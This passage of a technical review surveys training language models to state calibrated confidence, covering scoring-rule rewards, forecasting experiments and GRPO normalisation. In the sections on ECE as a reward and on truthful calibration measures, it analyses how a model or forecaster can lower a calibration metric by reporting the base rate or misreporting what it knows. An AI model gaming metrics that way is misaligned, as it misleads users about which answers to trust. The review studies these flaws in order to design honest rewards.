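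RLCR has a large advantage over correctness training alone but only a small one over the separate classifier. RLCR's Brier score is 0.21 and the classifier's is 0.22, and each is within the other's margin of error. RLCR's practical benefit is that it needs only one model, while the classifier method needs two.

Most of the calibration gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the prompt told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 to 113 tokens (words or pieces of words). Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

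Damani and colleagues also tried a reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above one half. It should therefore answer at both 60% and 95%, and it gets no extra reward for distinguishing them. When the researchers later told this model to always answer and state a confidence, its ECE was 0.31.

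On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidences were also fairly consistent with one another. If a model gives incompatible answers to the same question in separate attempts, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's sums clustered around 1, although the reward has no term for these sums.

The mathematics results were more mixed. The researchers trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error. Averaged over three benchmarks, RLCR was 72.7% accurate and correctness training was 72.9% accurate. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.17. But the separate classifier matched RLCR on ECE and did better on the Brier score (0.15) and AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

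The RLCR model's written analyses of mathematics problems tended to be generic and rarely referred to particular steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore trained another version that first learned from 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This version caught up with the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.78, a Brier score of 0.14 and an ECE of 0.08.

### Training only the confidence

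In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes an answer, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and adjusts only how the model produces the confidence. Because the reward cannot affect the answers, a scoring rule is enough, without a separate term for correctness.

The reward uses the log score and keeps its penalties finite by clipping the confidence, replacing 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range. Confidences very close to the same end of the scale then get the same reward, but this hardly matters on a scale with eleven steps.

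Training Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, with a calibration reward on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset lowered its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained on the model's activations had a similar ECE and an AUROC of 0.82. Asking the model the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agreed gave the same AUROC as the probe but an ECE of 0.11, and requires generating many more answers.

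On a harder dataset, where each question has several right answers and about a quarter of the model's answers were right, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08. The AUROC reached only 0.69, so the model's confidence matched its overall accuracy better than it distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar separation on HotpotQA by taking the correctness-trained model and applying a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. The ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance and far below RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that correctness training may have left the model a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. Separation alone does not seem to be the problem, since Bani-Harouni and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.86 with it. They started from a model without this correctness training and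 used questions that depend on recall instead of evidence in the prompt.

### One reward for every tolerance of error

Some users would accept an answer that is probably right, while others want the model to abstain unless it is nearly certain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train a model directly to follow such preferences. The prompt stated a threshold t, and the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is −3 when t = 0.75. The expected reward for answering is therefore positive exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

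Training failed even though the incentive was sound. The threshold in the prompt had little effect on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, which refused to answer too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

Wu and colleagues then asked the model for a confidence q and assumed that a program would show the answer only when q was at least t. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for silence. A right or wrong answer then earns 2y − 1 for every threshold up to q, and silence earns 2t − 1 for every threshold above it. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is

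q(2y − 1) + (q − q²) = 2qy − q².

Since y is 0 or 1, this equals y − (q − y)², the RLCR reward. That reward is therefore the average payoff from serving users whose tolerance for error the model has no information about. If users with extreme tolerances are more common than moderate ones, the same calculation can produce a version of the log score.

This approach worked much better. Wu and colleagues trained the model on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They measured calibration with a smoothed ECE, which does not depend on the choice of bins. The calibration error was 0.56 after correctness training and 0.18 with the calibration reward, and the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. On the easier 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.03. Accuracy was slightly higher with the calibration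 reward on both sets, but with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 was asked to state its confidence on BeyondAIME. It solved 68% of the problems, against 40% for the small model, and was slightly better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.16. But its AUROC was only 0.71, so the small model's confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

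The lowest calibration error came from the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. PPO is the reinforcement learning method behind most of these experiments. With a correctness reward, the critic's prediction at the end of a response estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the critic learns it by minimising squared error, as under a Brier reward. Used as a confidence, this estimate had a calibration error of 0.06 on BeyondAIME and an AUROC of 0.88. The critic gives developers a usable confidence with almost no extra training, but the language model itself does not output it.

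Wu and colleagues also asked for a confidence in each step of a solution, although the grader checked only the final answer. They first applied the scoring rule to the product of the step confidences. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be a fair estimate for the whole solution even if several steps are plainly wrong and should have far less than 80%. A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal only for the number it scores, which here was the product. Scoring the lowest step confidence instead pushes the model to find the weakest step, and it raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model.

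A developer might also use confidence to choose among several attempts at the same question. Damani and colleagues found that weighting each attempt's vote by its stated confidence gave more right answers than a simple majority vote. Wu and colleagues point out that calibration does not guarantee this benefit. If a model produces one right and one wrong answer to a question and gives each a confidence of one half, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help choose between them.

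### The same rule without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has to sample a confidence, score it and adjust the model. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so before it writes a percentage, it has a probability for each number from 0 to 100. The method computes the Brier score that each number would receive and averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities. Ordinary supervised training can then reduce this average directly. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p.

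The table shows in-domain results, from the same kind of questions as in training. The RLCR rows also reflect a change in accuracy, because RLCR trains the answers as well as the confidence.

| Study | Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.34 | 0.23 |
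| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.42 |
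| Li and colleagues | Ministral-8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Calibration improved in every model, under two scoring rules and with or without reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a scoring rule can correct most of a small model's overconfidence on familiar questions. The remaining expected calibration error ranges from 0.03 to 0.42, and the theory does not explain why it varies so much. Both extremes come from Qwen2.5-7B, in two studies that used different training methods and different versions of the HotpotQA questions, so the cause is hard to isolate.

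### Forecasts of real events

The answers to trivia questions are already known. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead applied a scoring rule to forecasts of events that had not yet happened at the forecast date. They also used a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, with about 12 billion active at a time.

The training set contained 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The model came out in July 2025, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. For each forecast, the model searched an archive of news articles published up to that date, read those it selected, optionally ran calculations, and gave a probability for every possible outcome. Most events had several forecast dates, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks.

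The reward was the negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted output and no term for correctness. The model spread its probability over a fixed list of outcomes and could not influence which one occurred, so it could improve its expected Brier score only by forecasting better.

With several possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. If a forecaster gives 100% to an outcome that doesn't happen, the error is 1 for that outcome and 1 for the one that does, so the score runs from 0 to 2. Even with two outcomes, this sum is twice the score used so far, so the figures below are not comparable with those for trivia and mathematics. Equal probabilities for K outcomes score 1 − 1/K, or 0.75 when there are four.

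Ye and colleagues tested the model on events from March to May 2026. They took 230 from Forecast-Dojo, the benchmark that also supplied the training events, and 343 from FutureX.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo, Brier | Forecast-Dojo, accuracy | FutureX, Brier | FutureX, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
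| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Before training, the model's probabilities on Forecast-Dojo were only slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability, even though it picked the right outcome almost twice as often as chance. Training brought it level with Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used the same tools, on Forecast-Dojo and close to it on FutureX. The trained model still did worse than the crowd. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, it gave the outcome that occurred about two thirds as much probability as the crowd did, up from about half before training.

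A model can improve its Brier score by finding better evidence or by drawing better probabilities from the same evidence. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model had found before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search. The articles found after training improved the Brier score of every one of these models, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model's score was about 0.06 better than the original's. Most of the gain therefore came from how the model turned evidence into probabilities, which is what the scoring rule rewards most directly.

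Part of that skill did not depend on the articles. Given only the question, the trained model still beat the original by 0.035, so it had also learned better default probabilities.

Scoring several forecasts for each event, made on different dates, also helped. The full version scored 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo, while a version trained on only one date per event did worse, scoring 0.668. The difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, when the least evidence was available.

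### Larger and commercial models

AlphaBet shows that a scoring rule can improve probabilities in a model of over 100 billion parameters. The experiments on a model's confidence in its own answers used models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results in larger models but lacked the computing power to check.

Companies that sell AI have taken part in this research. Wu and several of his co-authors worked at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, and Ye did the AlphaBet work during an internship at Amazon. Both teams trained open-weight models from other developers, so their papers don't show whether ByteDance or Amazon uses such rewards in its own products.

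Commercial models provide only indirect evidence of what calibration rewards achieve. When Wu and colleagues asked several of them for their confidence on BeyondAIME, accuracy rose clearly with stated confidence for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, but hardly varied with it for other leading models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI may have trained its models to report confidence, using a scoring rule or another method, or the ability may be a by-product of other training.

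## Can a model succeed by repeating the base rate?

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything useful about a particular case. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of weather that alternates strictly between rainy and dry days. One forecaster has noticed the pattern and says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Over any even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first predicts which days will be rainy. A third forecaster has also noticed the pattern but says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones, so she is the only one of the three with a calibration error.

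The forecaster who always says 50% is giving a base-rate forecast, which states the overall frequency for every case. A language model could similarly report its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer, but its users would still not know which answers to check.

### Passing a calibration test on any sequence

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing how often it rains. The method must involve randomness, because any method without it fails on some sequence of outcomes. For example, it might rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who randomises can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the sequence.

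In forecast-hedging, a simple version of the trick, the forecaster keeps a running record for each probability he uses. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when he said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days when he said 50%. Today he tosses a weighted coin to choose between the two forecasts. Rain would worsen the 40% record if he says 40% but improve the 50% record if he says 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right weights, these effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains, so the errors grow far more slowly than the number of days. This works even if someone who knows the method chooses the weather, as long as that person doesn't know how the coin will land.

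This forecaster never needs to look at the sky. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Calibeating Made Simple* that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. Forecast-hedging requires feedback after each forecast, which a model answering a fixed test set doesn't get, but such a model can use the even easier method of repeating the base rate.

Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can become calibrated without giving up what he knows. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. In the long run, this method achieves what they call "calibeating", which means it beats the original Brier score by at least the original calibration error, the average squared gap between the forecasts and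 the frequency of rain on the days they were given.

Using past outcomes to correct a forecaster's probabilities adds little loss. Chen and colleagues show that under the Brier and log scores, for a fixed set of forecast values, the total loss from having to learn the corrections grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts. But if a forecaster gives rainy and dry days the same probability, telling them apart requires some knowledge of the weather.

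The choice of scoring rule matters for sorting the cases informatively but hardly for calibration. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that forecasts which become calibrated under the Brier score also become calibrated under every bounded proper score. Calibeating does not carry over this way, because two proper scores can give opposite rankings of how informative two ways of sorting the cases are.

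### ECE as a reward

Rewarding a model for low ECE can teach it to report the base rate even when it can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 100 of them and a 30% chance on the other 100, and it can distinguish the two groups. If it reports 0.9 and 0.3, chance variation in the number of right answers produces an average ECE of about 0.030. If it reports the base rate of 0.6 for every answer, the average ECE is about 0.022, which would earn a higher reward.

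The base-rate forecast has this advantage in general. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, on all previously known calibration measures, replacing every report with the average report never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE because it takes the absolute gap in each bin before averaging, so too many right answers in one bin cannot offset too few in another. When all the reports are the same, they share one bin and the deviations cancel.

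In an extreme case, the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and the ECE has a separate bin for every distinct report. An honest forecaster has one case in each bin and an ECE of at least one third, however many cases there are. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. Hartline and colleagues point out that even a slightly wrong constant, such as 0.51, would beat the honest forecaster.

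A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can lower her ECE by misreporting what she knows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) considers events in blocks of three, where the first is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. Honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%, but they usually have a small ECE because the coins rarely come up 1 exactly half the time. A strategic forecaster says 50% for the coin and then 50% again for one of the other two events. She chooses the second event if the coin came up 1 and the third if it came up 0. Her 50% forecasts then come true exactly half the time, so her ECE is zero, but her total Brier penalty per block doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

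### What the Brier score rewards

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the Brier score that shows why it behaves differently. To derive it, we group the cases by stated confidence. Group k contains a share wₖ of the cases, has stated confidence qₖ, and has outcome 1 in a fraction fₖ of its cases. The overall frequency of outcome 1 is f.

Within a group, everyone gets the same forecast, so the algebra for a single question applies with fₖ in place of p. The group's average Brier score is

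(qₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖ fₖ(1 − fₖ).

The second sum is the variance of the outcomes within groups. The total variance, f(1 − f), equals this variance within groups plus the variance between them, which is Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)². Substituting for the second sum gives Murphy's decomposition:

Brier = Σ wₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

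The three terms are miscalibration, resolution and outcome variance. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequencies differ between cases that received different forecasts. It is subtracted, so more resolution gives a lower, better score. A base-rate forecast is the same for every case, so its resolution is zero.

The table applies the decomposition to the model with success probabilities of 90% and 30%, ignoring chance variation.

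| Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every question | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 for every question | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 for the easy half, 0 for the hard half | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 for the easy half, 0.3 for the hard half | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | **0.15** | 0 |

The informed forecast has a Brier score of 0.15 and the base-rate forecast 0.24 (lower is better), so a proper score rewards knowledge. The crude forecast of 1 and 0 also beats the base rate, although its ECE is far worse. The informed forecast does better on the log score too, averaging −0.47 against −0.67 for the base rate (higher is better). Foster and Hart (2026) show that every proper score splits into a calibration term and a term for how well the forecasts sort the cases.

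Proper scores are unsuitable for measuring calibration alone. As Haghtalab and colleagues note, a forecaster who says 50% for fair coins is perfectly calibrated but still has a Brier score of 0.25. They constructed a calibration measure that counts only a random selection of the forecasts. The forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so she gains little by misreporting later forecasts to offset them, and honest forecasting scores within a constant factor of the best possible result.

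*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for forecasts made one after another, no measure can both make honesty exactly optimal and reliably tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. This is because rare bad luck can make dishonesty pay off. Suppose 20 fair coins all come up 0, and the next 20 events are certain to happen. A forecaster who kept saying 50% would then have a record that looks perfect. Such a run of coins has a probability of about one in a million. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which the possible gain from dishonesty is exponentially small. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that even a measure built from proper scores can fail to make honesty optimal if it takes the worst result over all of them.

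When the forecaster submits all her forecasts at once, a calibration measure can make honest reporting exactly optimal. For a random threshold, Hartline and colleagues' measure sums the differences between reports and outcomes separately for reports below and above the threshold. It squares the two sums, adds the squares, divides by the square of the number of cases, and averages the result over thresholds. But this measure would reward knowledge only weakly. For 200 questions drawn at random from the two kinds in the table, its expected value is 0.00075 for the informed forecast and 0.0012 for the base-rate forecast. The difference is the resolution of 0.09 divided by 200, whereas under the Brier score it is the full 0.09.

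### Published scores against a constant forecast

Murphy's decomposition gives a simple test for published results. A model that is right a fraction f of the time can get a Brier score of f(1 − f) by always reporting f as its confidence. To do better, it must distinguish the questions it is more likely to get right from those it is less likely to get right.

On HotpotQA, the model that Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR had an accuracy of 62.1% and a Brier score of 0.21. With the same answers, it would have scored 0.379 by always claiming certainty and 0.235 by always reporting 0.621. A constant forecast would therefore have achieved roughly 85% of the model's improvement over always claiming certainty, without distinguishing between questions. The correctness-trained model scored 0.37, no better than if it had claimed certainty every time. The linear probe had a respectable ECE of 0.10,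 but its Brier score of 0.24 was slightly worse than the 0.233 available from a constant forecast.

The RLCR model did not state a constant confidence, since its AUROC was 0.69 and a constant would score 0.5. The comparison shows only that most of the headline gain did not require telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It also somewhat favors the constant, which is set to the model's accuracy on the test itself.

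Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with the same reward on mathematics. The model scored an average of 0.144 over eight benchmarks, while giving the same confidence for every answer would have scored 0.226. Part of this larger gain may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, since they range from school arithmetic to competition problems. A model could beat a constant confidence by recognising the type of problem, without being able to judge its own answer to a particular problem.

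*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports results on real events for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, trained under five proper scoring rules. Of the 965 test events, 28.5% happened, so a constant forecast of 28.5% scores 0.204. A model that had learned only the base rate in the training data, 27.0%, would also have scored 0.204. The best trained model scored 0.165.

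| Model and questions | Share of correct answers or events that happened | Brier score of a constant | Brier score of the model | Improvement over the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.233 | 0.24 | none |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.235 | 0.21 | about 11% |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.198 | 0.17 | about 14% |
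| Damani and colleagues, mathematics, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.198 | 0.15 | about 24% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics, RLCR | 65.3% | 0.226 | 0.144 | 36% |
| Turtel and colleagues, news events, before training | 28.5% | 0.204 | 0.186 | 9% |
| Turtel and colleagues, news events, after training | 28.5% | 0.204 | 0.165 | 19% |

Turtel and colleagues' model already beat the constant before training, and training roughly doubled its advantage. The ECE fell from 0.11 to 0.06 while the AUROC rose only from 0.72 to 0.75, which suggests that better calibration accounted for a good part of the gain. The remaining score of 0.165 is hard to interpret because nobody knows how predictable these events were. If they were like fair coin flips, even the best possible forecaster would do no better than a constant.

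### Why training can stall near a constant

The scoring rule rewards discrimination, but a model tends to learn the average first during training. Consider again the model whose success probability p is 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones, and suppose its confidence q starts at 1 on every question. The slope of the expected Brier score is 2(q − p), which is initially 0.2 for the easy questions and 1.4 for the hard ones. Both slopes are positive, so lowering confidence across the board at first improves the score on every question. Below 0.9, lowering it further worsens the score on the easy questions, but the improvement on the hard ones is larger until confidence reaches 0.6, the average of the two probabilities.

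At that point the slopes are −0.6 and 0.6, so the easy questions pull the confidence up as strongly as the hard ones pull it down. If the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart, these pulls cancel and training stops changing the confidence. By then the Brier score has fallen from 0.40 to 0.24, almost two thirds of the possible improvement. To get the rest, the model must learn features that separate hard questions from easy ones, which is a much more complicated change than lowering its confidence on every question.

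GRPO can slow this second stage further. In the version Turtel and colleagues used, the model makes eight forecasts for the same event, and the algorithm reinforces each according to its score minus the group's average. If all eight forecasts are 27%, every difference is zero whether or not the event happens, so the model learns nothing from them.

When a model answers questions itself, its responses to one question can differ in correctness, so they can earn different rewards even with the same confidence. If every response states a confidence of 0.6, the RLCR reward is 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one. Training then favours the reasoning that led to the right answer. But no response in the group states a confidence of 0.3, so training can't compare the reward for 0.3 with the reward for 0.6.

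Models often state the same or nearly the same confidence for different answers. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B. Each model gave most of its answers one of a few high confidence values and stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. The values clustered in the same way for wrong answers as for right ones.

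When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise, and the model still used few distinct confidence values for each question. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the benchmark MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the model states confidence value i with probability πᵢ, which it computes from a set of adjustable scores called logits. If uᵢ is the expected reward for stating that value and J is the model's current average reward, the gradient for the corresponding logit is

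πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

A value that the model rarely states has a small πᵢ, so training raises its logit only slightly, even if its reward would be high. For example, a model might choose between confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 on a question with a success probability of 0.3. If it states 0.3 in half of its responses, the gradient towards 0.3 is 0.09. If it states 0.3 in only 2% of them, the gradient is 0.007, about 13 times weaker. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight responses would include no response stating 0.3.

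The formula describes an ordinary policy gradient with the question and answer fixed. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which can enlarge the effect of a rare report but can't make one occur. Bunching doesn't completely prevent the model from telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In Wang and colleagues' results, the AUROC averaged over the eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after RLCR. Those figures fit poorly with the flat AUROC they saw during training, and suggest that bunching limits what the model learns about individual answers but doesn't stop it from learning.

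### Repairs for bunching

Wang and colleagues address this with CalibSFT, a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question, record which are correct, and replace each stated confidence with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the outcome of that response. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, correct responses get a target of 0.7 and incorrect ones get 0.2. The average target for the question is still 0.4, the same as its success rate.

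The model always solves some questions and never solves others, and 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model was trained on the whole scale. They trained it on the confidence in every response but on the reasoning only in correct responses, to avoid teaching it to imitate its mistakes.

They then ran five reinforcement learning methods from this starting point and from the original model. On the mathematics benchmarks, CalibSFT raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 and lowered the ECE by 0.01 to 0.14 across all five methods. For RLCR, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, the ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09, and the Brier score fell from 0.144 to 0.128. Average accuracy did not fall. The correlation between a benchmark's accuracy and the model's average confidence on it rose from 0.77 to 0.96, so confidence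 reflected difficulty much better.

CalibSFT alone reached an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.14, close to the figures for RLCR alone. The two methods seem to complement each other. However, the halfway targets can introduce a bias. In the example above, even if a model could identify a response as certainly wrong, CalibSFT would still train it to report 0.2 instead of its honest confidence of 0. The later reinforcement learning has to remove this bias, since the Brier reward for a wrong response is highest at 0.

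The number of available confidence values also matters. When Wang and colleagues limited the model's confidence ratings to "low", "medium" or "high", RLCR without CalibSFT reached an AUROC of 0.74. It reached 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9 and 0.82 with percentages. CalibSFT helped in every format.

ConfTuner, the supervised method of Li and colleagues, doesn't rely on the model happening to sample a rare value. But it weights each value's score by the model's probability of stating that value, so the gradient is again πᵢ(uᵢ − J), which is still small for rare values.

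### When the base rate is an honest answer

A model may report the base rate because it has no better information or because it doesn't use the better information it has. Ye and colleagues separate these cases in the theory behind the AlphaBet forecasting system. For each forecast, they distinguish the best probability given every article available on that date, the best probability given the articles the model found, and the probability it reported. The information gap is the expected loss from the difference between the first two, and the reporting gap is the expected loss from the difference between the last two. They prove that for any strictly proper score, the shortfall from the best possible forecast is the sum of these gaps.

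Suppose half of a set of events have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 30% chance, and articles in a news archive reveal which are which. One model never finds those articles and reports 0.6 for every event. Under the Brier score, its information gap is 0.09 and its reporting gap is zero. Another model reads the articles but still reports 0.6 for every event, so its information gap is zero and its reporting gap is 0.09.

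The base rate is an honest answer from the first model. If it instead assigned 0.9 and 0.3 to events at random, its expected Brier score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.33, because spreading out the forecasts adds miscalibration without adding resolution. The second model's forecasts don't reflect what its evidence supports. Yet both models give the same forecasts, so they have the same Brier score, ECE and AUROC.

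Ye and colleagues define the reporting gap by comparison with an ideal reader who draws every conclusion that the articles support, so a gap doesn't prove that a model is concealing anything. The model may report the base rate because it read the right article and missed its significance. Either way, the reward favours improvement, though the theorem does not show that training will reduce both the information gap, which a better search can narrow, and the reporting gap, which better use of the articles can narrow.

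Most of AlphaBet's improvement remained when the original and trained models read the same articles, so training mainly narrowed the reporting gap. The better default probabilities the model learned are probably base rates for different kinds of event. Such forecasts have resolution, unlike a single number for all events. They may be the best honest answer when the question is the only evidence.

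## Does the training algorithm preserve the incentive?

A strictly proper scoring rule gives honest reports the highest average score, but training only estimates that average from a few sampled responses. It scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. If these adjustments are correct on average, they move the model towards honest reports. Some popular algorithms rescale the scores first, which can move the model towards a different report.

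For each prompt, GRPO samples G responses with rewards R₁ to R_G. It then gives each response an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it (or suppresses it, if the advantage is negative). In the original algorithm, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A common variant leaves out the division:

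Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean.

Subtracting the mean does no harm when each reward depends only on its own response. Ye and colleagues prove that, with G responses, the subtraction multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged. With eight responses, this is like lowering the learning rate by an eighth.

The result fails for rewards that depend on the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group's mean reward then trains the model to make each response beat the others. In one of the paper's experiments, the reward was meant to make a model's answers to opinion polls as varied as people's. With two responses per question, the model instead collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Scoring the calibration of a whole group and giving every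 response that same score would also fail, because every advantage would be zero. A scoring rule applied to each response separately avoids this problem.

### Dividing by the spread

The division by the standard deviation is more dangerous. To see why, write the slope of a smooth strictly proper reward in terms of a positive function w(q). As q rises, the reward changes at the rate (1 − q)w(q) when y = 1 and −q·w(q) when y = 0. For the Brier reward, w(q) is 2 everywhere, and for the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)). The expected slope is

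p(1 − q)w(q) − (1 − p)q·w(q) = (p − q)w(q),

which is positive below p and negative above it.

Now suppose a model forecasts the same event many times in a large group. Its reports cluster tightly around c with standard deviation s, and one outcome settles them all. If the event happens, the reward for a report r differs from the group's mean by about (1 − c)w(c)(r − c). If it doesn't, the difference is about −c·w(c)(r − c). Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives the average plain advantage:

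w(c)(p − c)(r − c).

This favours higher reports when the group is below p and lower ones when it is above p. It is zero at c = p, as it should be.

The standard deviation of the rewards also depends on the outcome. It is about (1 − c)w(c)s if the event happens and c·w(c)s if it doesn't. Dividing by it leaves (r − c)/s in the first case and −(r − c)/s in the second, so the average normalised advantage is

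(2p − 1)(r − c)/s.

The sign of this push no longer depends on whether c is above or below p. At p = 0.7 the push equals 0.4(r − c)/s, so training favours above-average reports whether c is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95, and confidence rises to the top of the scale. Switching to another smooth proper rule doesn't help, because w has cancelled too. The factor 2p − 1 is the expected slope of minus the absolute error, so the division has turned a strictly proper rule into an improper one that rewards rounding every belief to 0 or 1.

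The table shows this for the Brier reward with p = 0.7, when half the group gives one report and the other half gives a different one. Each figure is the advantage of the higher report.

| Reports in the group | Plain, event happens | Plain, event doesn't happen | Plain, average | Normalised, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.75 | +0.03 | −0.07 | 0 | +0.4 |
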